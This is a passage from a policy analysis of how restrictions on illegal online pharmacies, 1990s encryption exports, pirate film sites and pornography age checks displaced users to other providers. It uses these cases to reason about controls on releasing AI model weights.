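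### When the card networks closed accounts

In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the fines for banks that served illegal ones. Around the same time, card networks agreed with brand owners on a faster way to handle complaints. A company that made a drug or software would buy a copy from an illegal shop and send the evidence to the card network. The network then identified the shop's bank and told it to act or face a fine. Campaigners have since tried to put similar pressure on payment firms over AI tools that make sexual images without consent.

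In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the effects of complaints about sellers' merchant accounts by continuing to place orders. Over two years, they attempted 676 purchases from 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint, and the next purchase showed whether the seller had found another account.

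| After an account fell out of use | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sale through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next sale through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove drug sellers from bank to bank but put few out of business. The share that stopped selling was lower after a complaint, though with only four such cases the difference could easily be chance. Sellers still lost time with each move, and probably the money the old bank had kept back. Software sellers did much worse, and one participant in a Russian forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed.

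McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A large software maker had pursued every programme and then each new account, so no bank could expect to profit from taking such a client. Complaints about drugs were less consistent, and the drug trade was larger and more profitable. Drug sellers were still under pressure, however, and one advertiser complained in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

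Some sellers resisted by giving their bank a false description of the business, such as a grocery or a cosmetics shop. In 2010 nearly 90% of drug payments carried the correct code for the type of business, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a wrong one. Other sellers removed brand names and sold "sildenafil" instead of Viagra, because only the owner of a trademark could complain. This was a weakness in the method as a way to protect patients, since a bad pill is just as dangerous without the brand name.

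Sellers also tried to screen out investigators. Some telephoned new customers or demanded photo identification, and one illegal pharmacy began asking for a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. An advertiser for a programme that required identification reported that only about 10% of orders went through. The checks may also have distorted the results in the table, because a seller that recognized the researchers and turned them away would look like one that could no longer take card payments.

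A few sellers switched to cheques, money transfers, cash on delivery or Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had no success. They add that the success of such methods depends partly on whether customers can find another site that still takes cards. In 2012 drug buyers usually could, so the poor results from that time don't show what buyers would do if every seller lost card payments at once.

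### Search advertising, domains and parcels

Google came under pressure because it sold advertisements to Canadian pharmacies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, the company had known since 2003 that shipping prescription drugs from Canada to American customers was generally illegal, but had still helped some of the pharmacies improve their advertisements. In August 2011 it agreed to forfeit $500 million, which represented its revenue from these advertisements plus the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. By then Google had begun to require NABP certification, which excluded every Canadian pharmacy.

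Chesnes and colleagues measured how the ban affected clicks on pharmacy sites from September 2008 to September 2012. They estimated what would have happened without the ban by using a mix of other health sites, weighted to track the pharmacies' earlier traffic. Banned pharmacies lost clicks overall, but those with a PharmacyChecker or Canadian certificate made up part of the loss through unpaid search results. Uncertified sites made up much less, and after the settlement with Google became news, they were less likely to get any unpaid clicks.

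Healthcare Innovation's *Online sponsored ad ban has limited impact on consumer access* describes the ban as a limited success because motivated customers still found foreign pharmacies. That is fair if the aim was to stop imports, but the result looks better if the aim was to protect patients, since the buyers who kept going were mostly heading for the safer sites. However, the data track clicks rather than purchases, and a customer who stopped clicking on search results could still have answered a junk email.

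Experts disagree about how well suspending illegal pharmacies' domains works. NABP argues in *Disrupting Illegal Online Pharmacies* that registration companies should have to lock and suspend these domains. Suspension stops sales through a domain at once, but for a programme with 14,000 domains, the number suspended matters far more than the speed. NABP thinks large-scale suspension would disrupt even the networks that run thousands of sites. Levchenko and colleagues were more doubtful. Their earlier research had found that junk-email advertisers were very quick to work around such actions, and an effective campaign would need registration companies worldwide to cooperate.

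Police and customs officers also look for the parcels. INTERPOL, the international police organization, coordinates a yearly campaign called Operation Pangea. INTERPOL's *Global crackdown on illicit pharmaceuticals sees USD 15.5 million in seizures* (2026) reports that authorities in 90 countries and territories seized 6.42 million doses in two weeks in March 2026. They arrested 269 people and broke up 66 criminal groups.

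The drugs were worth $15.5 million, less than a quarter of what GlavMed and SpamIt sold in 2009. National results can be very small. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Operation Pangea XVIII* (2026) lists 19 consignments that Danish customs detained and six websites that the agency reported to the police.

Seizing parcels does little to a seller's finances because the contents are cheap. At GlavMed and SpamIt, the drugs and shipping together cost about 18% of the sale price. If customs had stopped one parcel in four and the seller had replaced every one, the seller would have sent 1.33 parcels for each delivery, at an extra cost of about 6% of revenue. With a profit margin of 10% to 20%, the business could have absorbed that. Seizures still keep some batches of dangerous pills from patients, and arrests can do sellers more lasting damage than lost stock.

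The online part of Operation Pangea is hard to judge from its totals. In 2021 INTERPOL counted 113,020 web links closed or removed, the most since the campaign began in 2008. In 2026 it counted about 5,700 websites, social media pages, channels and automated accounts disrupted. One website can have thousands of links, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the police did less or that there were fewer sellers.

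### Weight-loss drugs and peptides

The trade has since moved to new products such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, which are GLP-1 drugs that treat diabetes and also cause weight loss. The number of illegal sellers grew with demand, and Pharmacy Times describes an NABP report on how they take advantage of patients. INTERPOL says illicit versions often come from factories in Asia and sell online for as little as $10. During the 2026 operation, officers in Thailand found more than 300 vials of semaglutide and tirzepatide at a beauty clinic, which was storing them for customers who had ordered online.

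Some of the copies contain sibutramine, an older slimming drug that many countries have banned because it is linked to heart attacks and strokes. A patient who leaves a regulated pharmacy for one of these products may run a greater risk than before, which would put *r* above 1 for that patient. INTERPOL does not say how many of the copies contain sibutramine.

Other sellers offer peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, to people who want to gain muscle, lose fat or recover from injuries. Many began as laboratory materials and have no approved human dose. Sellers label them "research chemicals" or "cosmetic peptides" to avoid detection, much as the drug programmes of 2012 told banks that they were grocers. Australia, Ireland and New Zealand reported significant peptide seizures in 2026.

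Trademark law, which gave drug companies the right to complain to Visa, helps less here. A vial sold under a chemical's name may not infringe any trademark, and an unapproved peptide may have no brand owner to make test purchases. Companies can still act against sellers who imitate their products. In November 2026, a large drug company brought a trademark claim in London to keep fake weight-loss products from British consumers, according to Life Sciences IP Review.

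Payment pressure also works only on sellers who need to accept cards. Someone who sells through a private messaging channel and takes cryptocurrency or a direct bank transfer has no merchant account to lose. Buyers who pay this way give up a cardholder's right to dispute the payment, and the experience of 2012 suggests that most people then found paying without a card too risky or too much trouble. But cryptocurrency is far more familiar now, and someone who has joined a sellers' channel to get a cheap injection may be more willing to use it than someone who clicked on a junk email. Card networks probably have less power over this part of the market than they had over GlavMed.

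### Cheaper lawful supply

If people buy drugs illegally because lawful ones cost too much, cheaper lawful drugs should shrink the illegal trade. Viagra offers a rough test, since generic versions have been sold lawfully in the United States since late 2017. Erectile dysfunction drugs and related products made up 73% of GlavMed's orders and 79% of SpamIt's between 2007 and 2010. They were still the largest category in the 2026 INTERPOL operation, but accounted for only 11% of the doses seized.

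That is weak evidence that cheap generics drew customers away. The earlier figures count orders placed with two businesses, mostly by American customers. The later ones count doses that officers seized in 90 countries, including African states where most of the seized medicines were essential ones such as antibiotics and painkillers. Illegal sales of Viagra and its copies could have held steady while sales of other products grew.

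A lower price should make the most difference to patients with ordinary illnesses, who have few other reasons to buy abroad. They could already get genuine brand-name drugs from certified foreign pharmacies at about half the American price, so lawful access to those prices would remove most of their reason to try an uncertified site. Lower prices would make much less difference to people who want opiates without a doctor's approval or a peptide that no regulator has approved. Weight-loss drugs fall in between. Few lawful sellers could match a price of $10, but many buyers would probably pay more for a product they could trust.

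Enforcement against illegal pharmacies depended on sellers needing card payments to reach ordinary customers, and on someone complaining to the card networks each time a seller found another bank.

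## Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software is more like the weights of an AI model than ships, bank deposits or pills are, because someone who has downloaded it needs nothing more from whoever wrote it and can pass on perfect copies for free. An illegal pharmacy, by contrast, has to collect a payment and send a parcel for every order. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad but did not restrict its use at home.

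### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message with an *algorithm*, a mathematical procedure, and a *key*, which works like a password. If the algorithm has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit in the key doubles their number. A computer that tries a million keys a second would get through every 40-bit key in about 13 days. Trying every 56-bit key would take it about 2,300 years, but a few thousand such computers could do it in months. No realistic number of computers could try every 128-bit key.

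Until late 1996, the State Department controlled encryption as a weapon. Products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the US Munitions List, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, so exporting them required a licence. The Clinton administration then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key.

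The US government wanted to keep reading foreign messages. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), warned that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their communications, as foreign armies already did. Under the rules described in that opinion, posting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Other software was exempt from the export controls if it was already public or available from foreign suppliers, but encryption software was not.

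Under the export rules, anyone could send printed source code abroad, but sending the same text on a floppy disk required a licence. *Source code* is the text that a programmer writes and other programmers can read. A computer converts it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that it runs.

American companies therefore sold foreign customers weaker versions of their products, which became known as *export grade*. A web browser that someone in Chicago could get with 128-bit encryption came with 40-bit encryption in Munich.

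### The release of PGP

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated for about three years whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

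By then, convicting Zimmermann could not have brought back the copies already distributed. The investigation may still have deterred others. A law professor told the court in the Bernstein case about censoring academic work for fear of breaking the rules. Software companies had said in a government-commissioned study that they avoided criticizing the officials who decided on their licences.

PGP also showed how little the export controls on disks achieved while paper was exempt. MIT Press published its source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version from print and turned it back into working software. The government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but enforcing that would have meant stopping books at the border.

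### Products from other countries

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The United Kingdom made 139 and Germany 104, followed by Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. An earlier survey had found 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

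Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey. The count is probably sound, but it's less impressive than it looks. Only 167 of the products, about a fifth, used algorithms that the survey classed as strong, and many of the others used a 56-bit standard that was being phased out. Some of the growth in the count since 1997 came from finding products that already existed then. Like the counts of AI models without refusals, the survey didn't measure how many people used each product.

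In one clear case of displacement, US export rules led German banks to buy from a local supplier. The banks wanted to offer banking over the internet, but the rules kept strong encryption out of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers they could get. Brokat, a company founded in Stuttgart in 1994, supplied it as a separate program. By 1998 Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to a committee that advised the US government. Encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American companies had also lost sales of other banking software. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product that routed traffic from a 40-bit browser through a program with 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the American browser and replace only its weakened encryption.

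Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the first survey seventeen years later, in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. By then the argument was over whether governments should require *backdoors*, hidden ways for the police to read encrypted data. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had 112, the United Kingdom 54, Canada 47, France 41 and Sweden 33. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source.

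Very few products from the 1999 survey were still on the list, so encryption products had remained available even though almost all the suppliers had changed. Some products could also move to other countries. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, which encrypts hard disks, abandoned it in 2014, and other people continued it as separate projects in France, Germany and Tanzania. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland that year.

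Schneier and colleagues conclude that a backdoor law would mostly affect innocent users, because any smart criminal would switch to a foreign product. But they rely on marketing material for their view that foreign products are as good as American ones, and they accept that American products are the most widely used. They also concede that a backdoor would catch criminals too careless or lazy to switch. They expect those criminals to make other mistakes the police could use, but give no figures.

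### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He had noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not *hash functions*, which turn any input into a short code of fixed length, and that a programmer could easily use a hash function to build an encryption program. He wrote Snuffle partly to show that this distinction made no sense. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition. He would need a licence for the program, for instructions in English and for an academic paper on the method, although the department later dropped the requirement for the paper.

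Bernstein sued in 1995, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code because cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was a *prior restraint* on speech, which American courts very rarely allow. The majority found the rules unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, applications referred to the president had no time limit, and courts could not review the decisions.

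In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that source code is mainly a tool, since most people who download an encryption program want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code. That omission matters again in the current debate over whether model weights are speech.

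The victory lasted less than five months. In September, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. Before the rehearing could take place, the government changed the rules, and the judges sent the case back to the lower court. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), he lost in 2003 for lack of *standing*, meaning that he had not shown that the rules threatened him personally. The government had assured the judge that it would not enforce several parts of the new rules. In his press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein promised to return to court if officials changed their minds.

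Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department decided that four of the five programs he submitted needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter from his textbook containing such code, but might need a licence to export an electronic copy. The Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Unlike the opinion in Bernstein's case, this one stood.

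But the Sixth Circuit added that national security can outweigh free speech, and that courts should consider what a program does as well as what it expresses. To justify a restriction, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it in a direct and material way. The existence of hundreds of foreign products would have weakened the government's case on that point. The court left the question undecided and sent Junger's case back for reconsideration under the new rules. So neither case settled whether the United States may require a licence to publish encryption source code, and neither dealt with programs in the form that computers run.

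### The new rules of January 2000

The government announced a change of policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect. American companies could now export encryption with keys of any length to almost any customer except foreign governments, usually after a technical review. They could export widely available retail products to governments too. Exports to sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea remained banned. Anyone could publish open-source encryption code without a review if they emailed the bureau the code or its web address.

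Officials said the change would simplify the rules, protect privacy and give American companies new opportunities abroad. Commercial pressure was clearly important. Government advisers had warned in 1998 that the lack of strong encryption was a "deal breaker" for many business customers. A bill discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing would have allowed exports immediately wherever foreign products were equally strong. The bill got through committee in 1999 but no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

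Companies also feared that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The Bureau of Export Administration promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if this happened. In October 2000 it loosened the rules again for the EU and eight other countries, in another rule called *Revisions to Encryption Items*.

The courts probably had some influence too. The policy changed four months after Bernstein's victory, and the exemption for public source code removed most of what he and Junger had complained about. It also spared the government a final ruling that might have gone against it.

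### Evidence that the controls caused delay

Export controls may have kept strong encryption out of ordinary software for several years, and some of the best evidence comes from their opponents. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption. That description would make little sense if everyone who wanted strong encryption already had it.

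A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Hoffman and colleagues quote, found that American companies still dominated the world software market. According to the study, the controls may have discouraged these companies from improving the security of their general-purpose products. The NSA favoured the controls, so it had a reason to play down foreign competition. But the advisers who criticized the controls in 1998 also described customers stuck with weak American browsers, and Brokat's success depended on there being many such customers.

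In 1996, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended relaxing the controls gradually instead of abolishing them, although it thought widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and beneficial on balance.

These accounts are consistent if the controls affected two groups differently. People who knew they needed strong encryption could download PGP or buy a German product. For them, both *m* (the share of blocked harm that moves) and *r* (relative harm after the move) were close to 1, so the rule achieved almost nothing. Most people never chose an encryption product and used whatever came with their browser or email program. Few of them moved to stronger products, so an intelligence agency could keep reading messages that better default settings would have protected, including those of careless criminals and minor officials.

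The length of the delay is much less certain. Netscape introduced encrypted web connections in 1995 and the rules changed in January 2000, so the controls can account for at most about five years of delay in browsers. They can account for less at banks and online merchants, because the government had already relaxed the rules for them. Computers were also slow, encryption programs were hard to use, and many people saw no need for them. No one has separated the effects of these causes from those of the export rules. The value of the delay is even harder to judge, because only the intelligence agencies know what they learned from messages that stayed readable.

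### Export-grade code in 2015

The weakened encryption outlasted the rules that required it. Before a browser and a website's server exchange encrypted data, they agree on which kind of encryption to use. The standards of the 1990s included export-grade options so that American servers could communicate with browsers sold abroad. Nobody needed these options after 2000, but many programs still contained them.

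Experts knew about the old code and thought it was harmless, as Matthew Green explains in *Attack of the week* (2015). They believed that almost no servers still offered export-grade encryption and that a modern browser would choose something stronger anyway. Even if both failed, an attacker would have to break a 512-bit key, which seemed too much trouble to do for every connection. (These keys rest on a different kind of mathematics, so a 512-bit key of this type is far weaker than a 128-bit key of the ordinary kind.)

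In March 2015 researchers revealed a flaw called FREAK, which proved this reasoning wrong. An attacker intercepting a connection could ask the server for an export-grade key, and a bug made many browsers accept it although they had not requested one. Servers also kept the same key until someone restarted them, which happened rarely, so an attacker could break one key and use it against many visitors. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the key of the NSA's website for about $100, which let them insert content into the site but not enter the agency's internal network.

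A second flaw, Logjam, became public two months later. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4% of 539,000 popular secure websites still accepted export-grade keys of another type. Most of these sites used one of two large prime numbers. After a week of preparation for one of these primes, the team needed about a minute to break any connection that used it. The more common prime first appeared in Apache, a popular web server program, in 2005, five years after the government stopped requiring weak keys.

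Both attacks required a position between the user and the website, so Virus Bulletin considered FREAK more useful to government-backed spies than to ordinary criminals. It is unknown whether anyone used either flaw before the researchers published. Adrian and colleagues point out that the designers had meant only the NSA to be able to break 512-bit keys, but after two decades of faster computers and better mathematics, many others could break them too. Careful maintenance could have removed the old options years earlier, but a measure aimed at foreigners had left Americans exposed long after it stopped serving any purpose.

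### How far model weights resemble encryption software

Once a developer has published a model's weights, they are as hard to recall as PGP was. The comparison is much weaker before publication. One student wrote Snuffle, and 1990s computers could easily run strong encryption. Hundreds of small companies and volunteers could therefore supply it, and stopping one left all the others. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, and the largest models also need expensive machines to run. A rule that led a handful of developers to hold back their weights could reduce the supply of models far more than the export rules reduced the supply of encryption.

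A well-designed encryption program can stay secure for decades, so a single leaked copy may be all a user needs. An open-weight model falls behind newer ones within months, so someone who wants the latest abilities depends on a developer releasing another model. The old model remains just as dangerous, though, at least until defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

The delay in adopting encryption in the 1990s may be harder to repeat with AI. Encrypted email works only if the recipient can decrypt it, so a person who got hold of PGP still had to persuade others to use it. A criminal can use an open-weight model without anyone else adopting it.

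The encryption controls restricted only people who used the encryption that came with their software, and only while the large American companies that made the software wanted to sell the same products at home and abroad.

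## Pirate film sites and age checks on pornography

Researchers have used online records to measure what people did when they lost easy access to a pirate film site or a pornography site, whereas nobody counted the people who switched to foreign encryption software in the 1990s. These measurements help estimate *m*, the share of blocked harm that moves to an outside provider, although the researchers had to count visits, searches or hours instead of harm.

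### Three rounds of blocking in Britain

British courts dealt with film piracy by ordering internet providers to block pirate sites. Six companies supplied 98% of the market, so an order to those six could block a site for almost everyone in the country, wherever its owners were. The films stayed online, and users could still reach them through another pirate site, a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or a *virtual private network* (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

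*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of these blocks. In May 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site in the country, with a reported 3.7 million users. They blocked 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The data came from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. For 2014 the company supplied records on 24,620 individuals. For the earlier rounds it released only totals for ten groups of users, sorted by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand.

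The blocks applied to nearly everyone at once, so there was no untouched group to compare with. Danaher and colleagues compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users instead. Someone who never used The Pirate Bay lost nothing when it disappeared, so changes in that person's viewing reflect whatever else was happening, such as the growth of Netflix. In simplified form, the method estimates

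change in log(visits) = change common to everyone + *β* × earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites

The *β* for visits to paid streaming services after the 2014 blocks was 0.0104. This means that someone who had made ten visits a month to the blocked sites used paid streaming about 11% more than they otherwise would have (*e*^0.104 ≈ 1.11).

| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming |
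|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | down 80–95% | up at *torrent* sites, where users share files directly | up | no lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | down 80–90% | down at *cyberlockers*, which store files for download | up | up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | down 88% | down | no clear change | up 7–12% |

The percentage increases in paid streaming apply only to people who had used the blocked sites, and they start from a low base. For 2014, they amount to about one extra visit per person every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the blocks added 44,000 to 60,000 subscribers in Great Britain, equal to 2% or 3% of Netflix's growth in the United Kingdom that year. The film industry's gain was modest, but blocking The Pirate Bay alone had brought it no lasting gain.

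The Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the big studios, helps fund the research centre behind the study. Danaher told TorrentFreak (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*) that the centre guarantees the right to publish results whatever the studios say, and the studios would not have wanted the finding on The Pirate Bay. The study also followed users for only three months after each round, so people may have found new pirate sites later.

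### Why the number of blocked sites matters

A person who loses one pirate site probably knows another. If the courts block all the familiar ones together, that person has to search for a new site, learn to use it and risk downloading malicious software. A paid service may then seem less trouble. Danaher and colleagues think this extra effort is why the larger rounds of blocking worked.

The 2013 results suggest that blocks reduce piracy more by making it take effort than by frightening people into thinking the authorities have become stricter. Fear should have reduced piracy of every kind, but visits fell only at the cyberlockers that were still available, not at the remaining torrent sites. Many of the blocked sites were directories of links to files on cyberlockers, so losing them made those files harder to find and left torrents unaffected.

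Earlier research that Danaher and colleagues review follows the same pattern. When the authorities shut down Megaupload, a huge file-hosting site, the films stored there disappeared and digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. The films listed on Kino.to, a popular German directory of links, stayed online after the authorities shut it down, new directories appeared, and lawful viewing did not increase.

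For films, *m* depends on how many familiar alternatives a rule leaves open, but its value is harder to estimate. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay averaged 231 visits a month before the block and 12 afterwards, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Taken at face value, these figures suggest they replaced about a tenth of the lost visits. But lighter users were visiting torrent sites less that summer, so the block probably increased heavy users' visits to other torrent sites by more than the raw figures suggest. One visit can also produce many downloads, and the researchers could count visits only to sites they had identified.

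Visits to the remaining pirate sites fell after the 2014 blocks, which would suggest that *m* is close to zero. Part of the decline began before the blocks, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the decline. It is still encouraging that visits fell, because heavy displacement should have made them rise.

None of this measures the harm to film-makers, because the data don't record what people watched, bought or rented. A pirated film costs a studio money only if the viewer would otherwise have paid for it. For such a viewer, *r* (relative harm after the move) is about 1, because the studio loses the same sale whichever pirate site they use.

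### Age checks in American states

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check their visitors' ages in January 2023, and more than 20 other states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, one of the two largest sites, checked ages in Louisiana, where the state's system could confirm that visitors were over 18 without revealing their names, but withdrew from nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos, the other large site, is based in the Czech Republic and kept operating without age checks. American courts had treated both companies as doing business in the United States, but a fine is harder to enforce against a Czech company.

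In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google's public data on searches in each state. They compared states that had age-verification laws with a mix of states that didn't, much as the study of Google's ban on foreign pharmacies had used a mix of other health sites for comparison. They published their hypotheses and main method in advance to limit their freedom to pick convenient results, although they had already tried the method on Louisiana.

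In the three months after an age-check law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%, for VPNs by 23.6% and for "porn" by 4.3%. The results held up across 3,200 estimates with different assumptions, and the journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same figures. In Texas, where a legal challenge delayed the law, searches for Pornhub dropped only after the law came into force and the site withdrew.

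The first two percentages are of different totals, so they don't show that nearly everyone moved from one site to the other. Google publishes only how popular a term is compared with its own peak, not the number of searches. The rise in XVideos searches would replace 94% of the fall in Pornhub searches if both sites started with the same number, but only 47% if XVideos started with half as many. The study is good evidence that *m* was well above zero, but it doesn't show whether it was nearer a half or nearer one.

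Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Lang and colleagues found that searches for each site correlated closely with estimates of its traffic (0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos). That relationship may weaken once a law applies, because people have little reason to search for a site that has blocked them. Google may also place someone in Texas who uses a VPN in another state, so some of the searches missing from the Texas data may have come from people who were still watching Pornhub.

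A later study suggests that many of them were. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individuals' browsing time after the restrictions. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites,

- 50 were at sites that never restricted access,
- 30 continued at restricted sites through a VPN,
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones, and
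- 10 stopped.

VPNs therefore preserved three times as many hours as switching sites did, although searches for VPNs rose only half as much as searches for XVideos. A person may search for a VPN once and then use it for months.

These figures fit the displacement formula if an hour of viewing stands in for a unit of harm and *r* is 1. If VPN users count as having moved, the laws blocked 50 of the 100 hours and 40 of those came back, so *b* (the share blocked) is 0.5, *m* is 0.8 and the reduction is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10. If VPN users count as never blocked, *b* is 0.2, *m* is 0.5 and the reduction is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. The reduction is 10% either way, but *m* differs, so it is hard to interpret *m* without knowing what was counted as blocked.

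Preventing all displacement would still have left half the hours untouched, because they were at sites that ignored the laws from the start.

However, legislators wanted to reduce viewing by children, not by adults. Brown and colleagues studied restrictions that shut out users of every age, and Google's figures don't separate children from adults. Children might be less able than adults to get a VPN, or more determined to get around the restrictions. Lang and colleagues add that research on how pornography affects adolescents is mostly correlational, so even a good count of children's visits would leave the harm uncertain. Neither study compares what people saw on the sites they left with what they saw on the sites they moved to, and estimating *r* would require that comparison.

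### Britain since July 2025

Since July 25, 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, such as estimating a user's age from a photo of their face or matching them to an identity document. Adults who pass can keep using the site, so they have less reason to switch sites than people in Texas, where Pornhub blocked everyone. Many accepted the checks, and Ofcom, which enforces the act, reports more than 69 million completed checks at 32 pornography, social media and dating services between July and December 2025 (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026).

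The ten most popular pornography sites all now have age checks. In June 2026, 64 of the top 100 had them, up from 41 the previous August. Ten others blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 still showed pornography without a check. But the number in the top 100 with checks had been falling since January, because sites without checks were moving up the ranking. The top ten receive only about a fifth of British visits to adult sites, and the thousands of smaller sites are much less likely to check ages.

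Ofcom also followed estimated traffic at 58 sites. Daily visitors fell sharply at those that introduced checks. Among the 17 without checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. But average traffic across these 17 stayed broadly stable, so most of the lost visitors probably did not go there. They may have gone to smaller sites outside the sample, started using VPNs that the traffic estimates miss, or watched less.

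VPN use did rise. Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* cites Ofcom figures of roughly 650,000 daily users before the checks, 1.5 million in mid-August and about 900,000 in November. The lasting increase was therefore around 250,000 people a day, some of whom may have wanted a VPN for other reasons.

### Children's visits to sites without checks

Ofcom has data on children, which the American studies lack. It tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026, and 8% of the children visited a pornography site in a month. Half of these children, 4% of the panel, visited at least one site where pornography was freely available, while the rest visited only sites with age checks.

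This allows a rough estimate of displacement among children. About 7% of the panel visited a site with an age check, and roughly 3% of the panel visited both a site with a check and one without. So about four in ten of the children who visited a site with a check also visited one without. Some may have visited the unchecked site first or already known about it, in which case the check didn't cause the visit. The percentages are also small and rounded, so the true share could easily be a third or a half.

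Children left within 30 seconds in 87% of visits, and Ofcom suspects that many were moving quickly from site to site looking for one that would let them in. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in an earlier phase of the study, before the checks began, but visited 25 different sites in the later phase. Five children visited pornography sites in both phases, and their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. Five children are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the boy's search resembles what we would expect from the film study when a familiar site closes and others stay easy to find.

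A count of children can also be a poor guide to how much pornography they saw. Ofcom found that one child accounted for more than half the time the panel spent on these sites. It left that child out of its overall statistics and described the case separately. That is reasonable for describing a typical child, but if harm grows with time spent, the statistics leave out the child who was probably harmed most.

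Search engines make it easy to find pornography sites without age checks. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% came directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom searched for general pornographic terms in May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. A similar test of Bing in June gave 54%, but the tests differed too much to compare the two fairly. Google and Bing apply stricter settings to users they believe are children, but Ofcom's tests simulated a user who was not logged in. Both companies have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem. Danaher and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving pirate links down the search results led people to watch more films lawfully, so moving pornography sites without age checks down the results might also help.

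Children who find a site without age checks may also see worse material there. An association of law and technology academics warned Ofcom that users who move to non-compliant sites can come across pirated or illegal material. For those users *r* would be above 1, but nobody has measured how often users come across such material.
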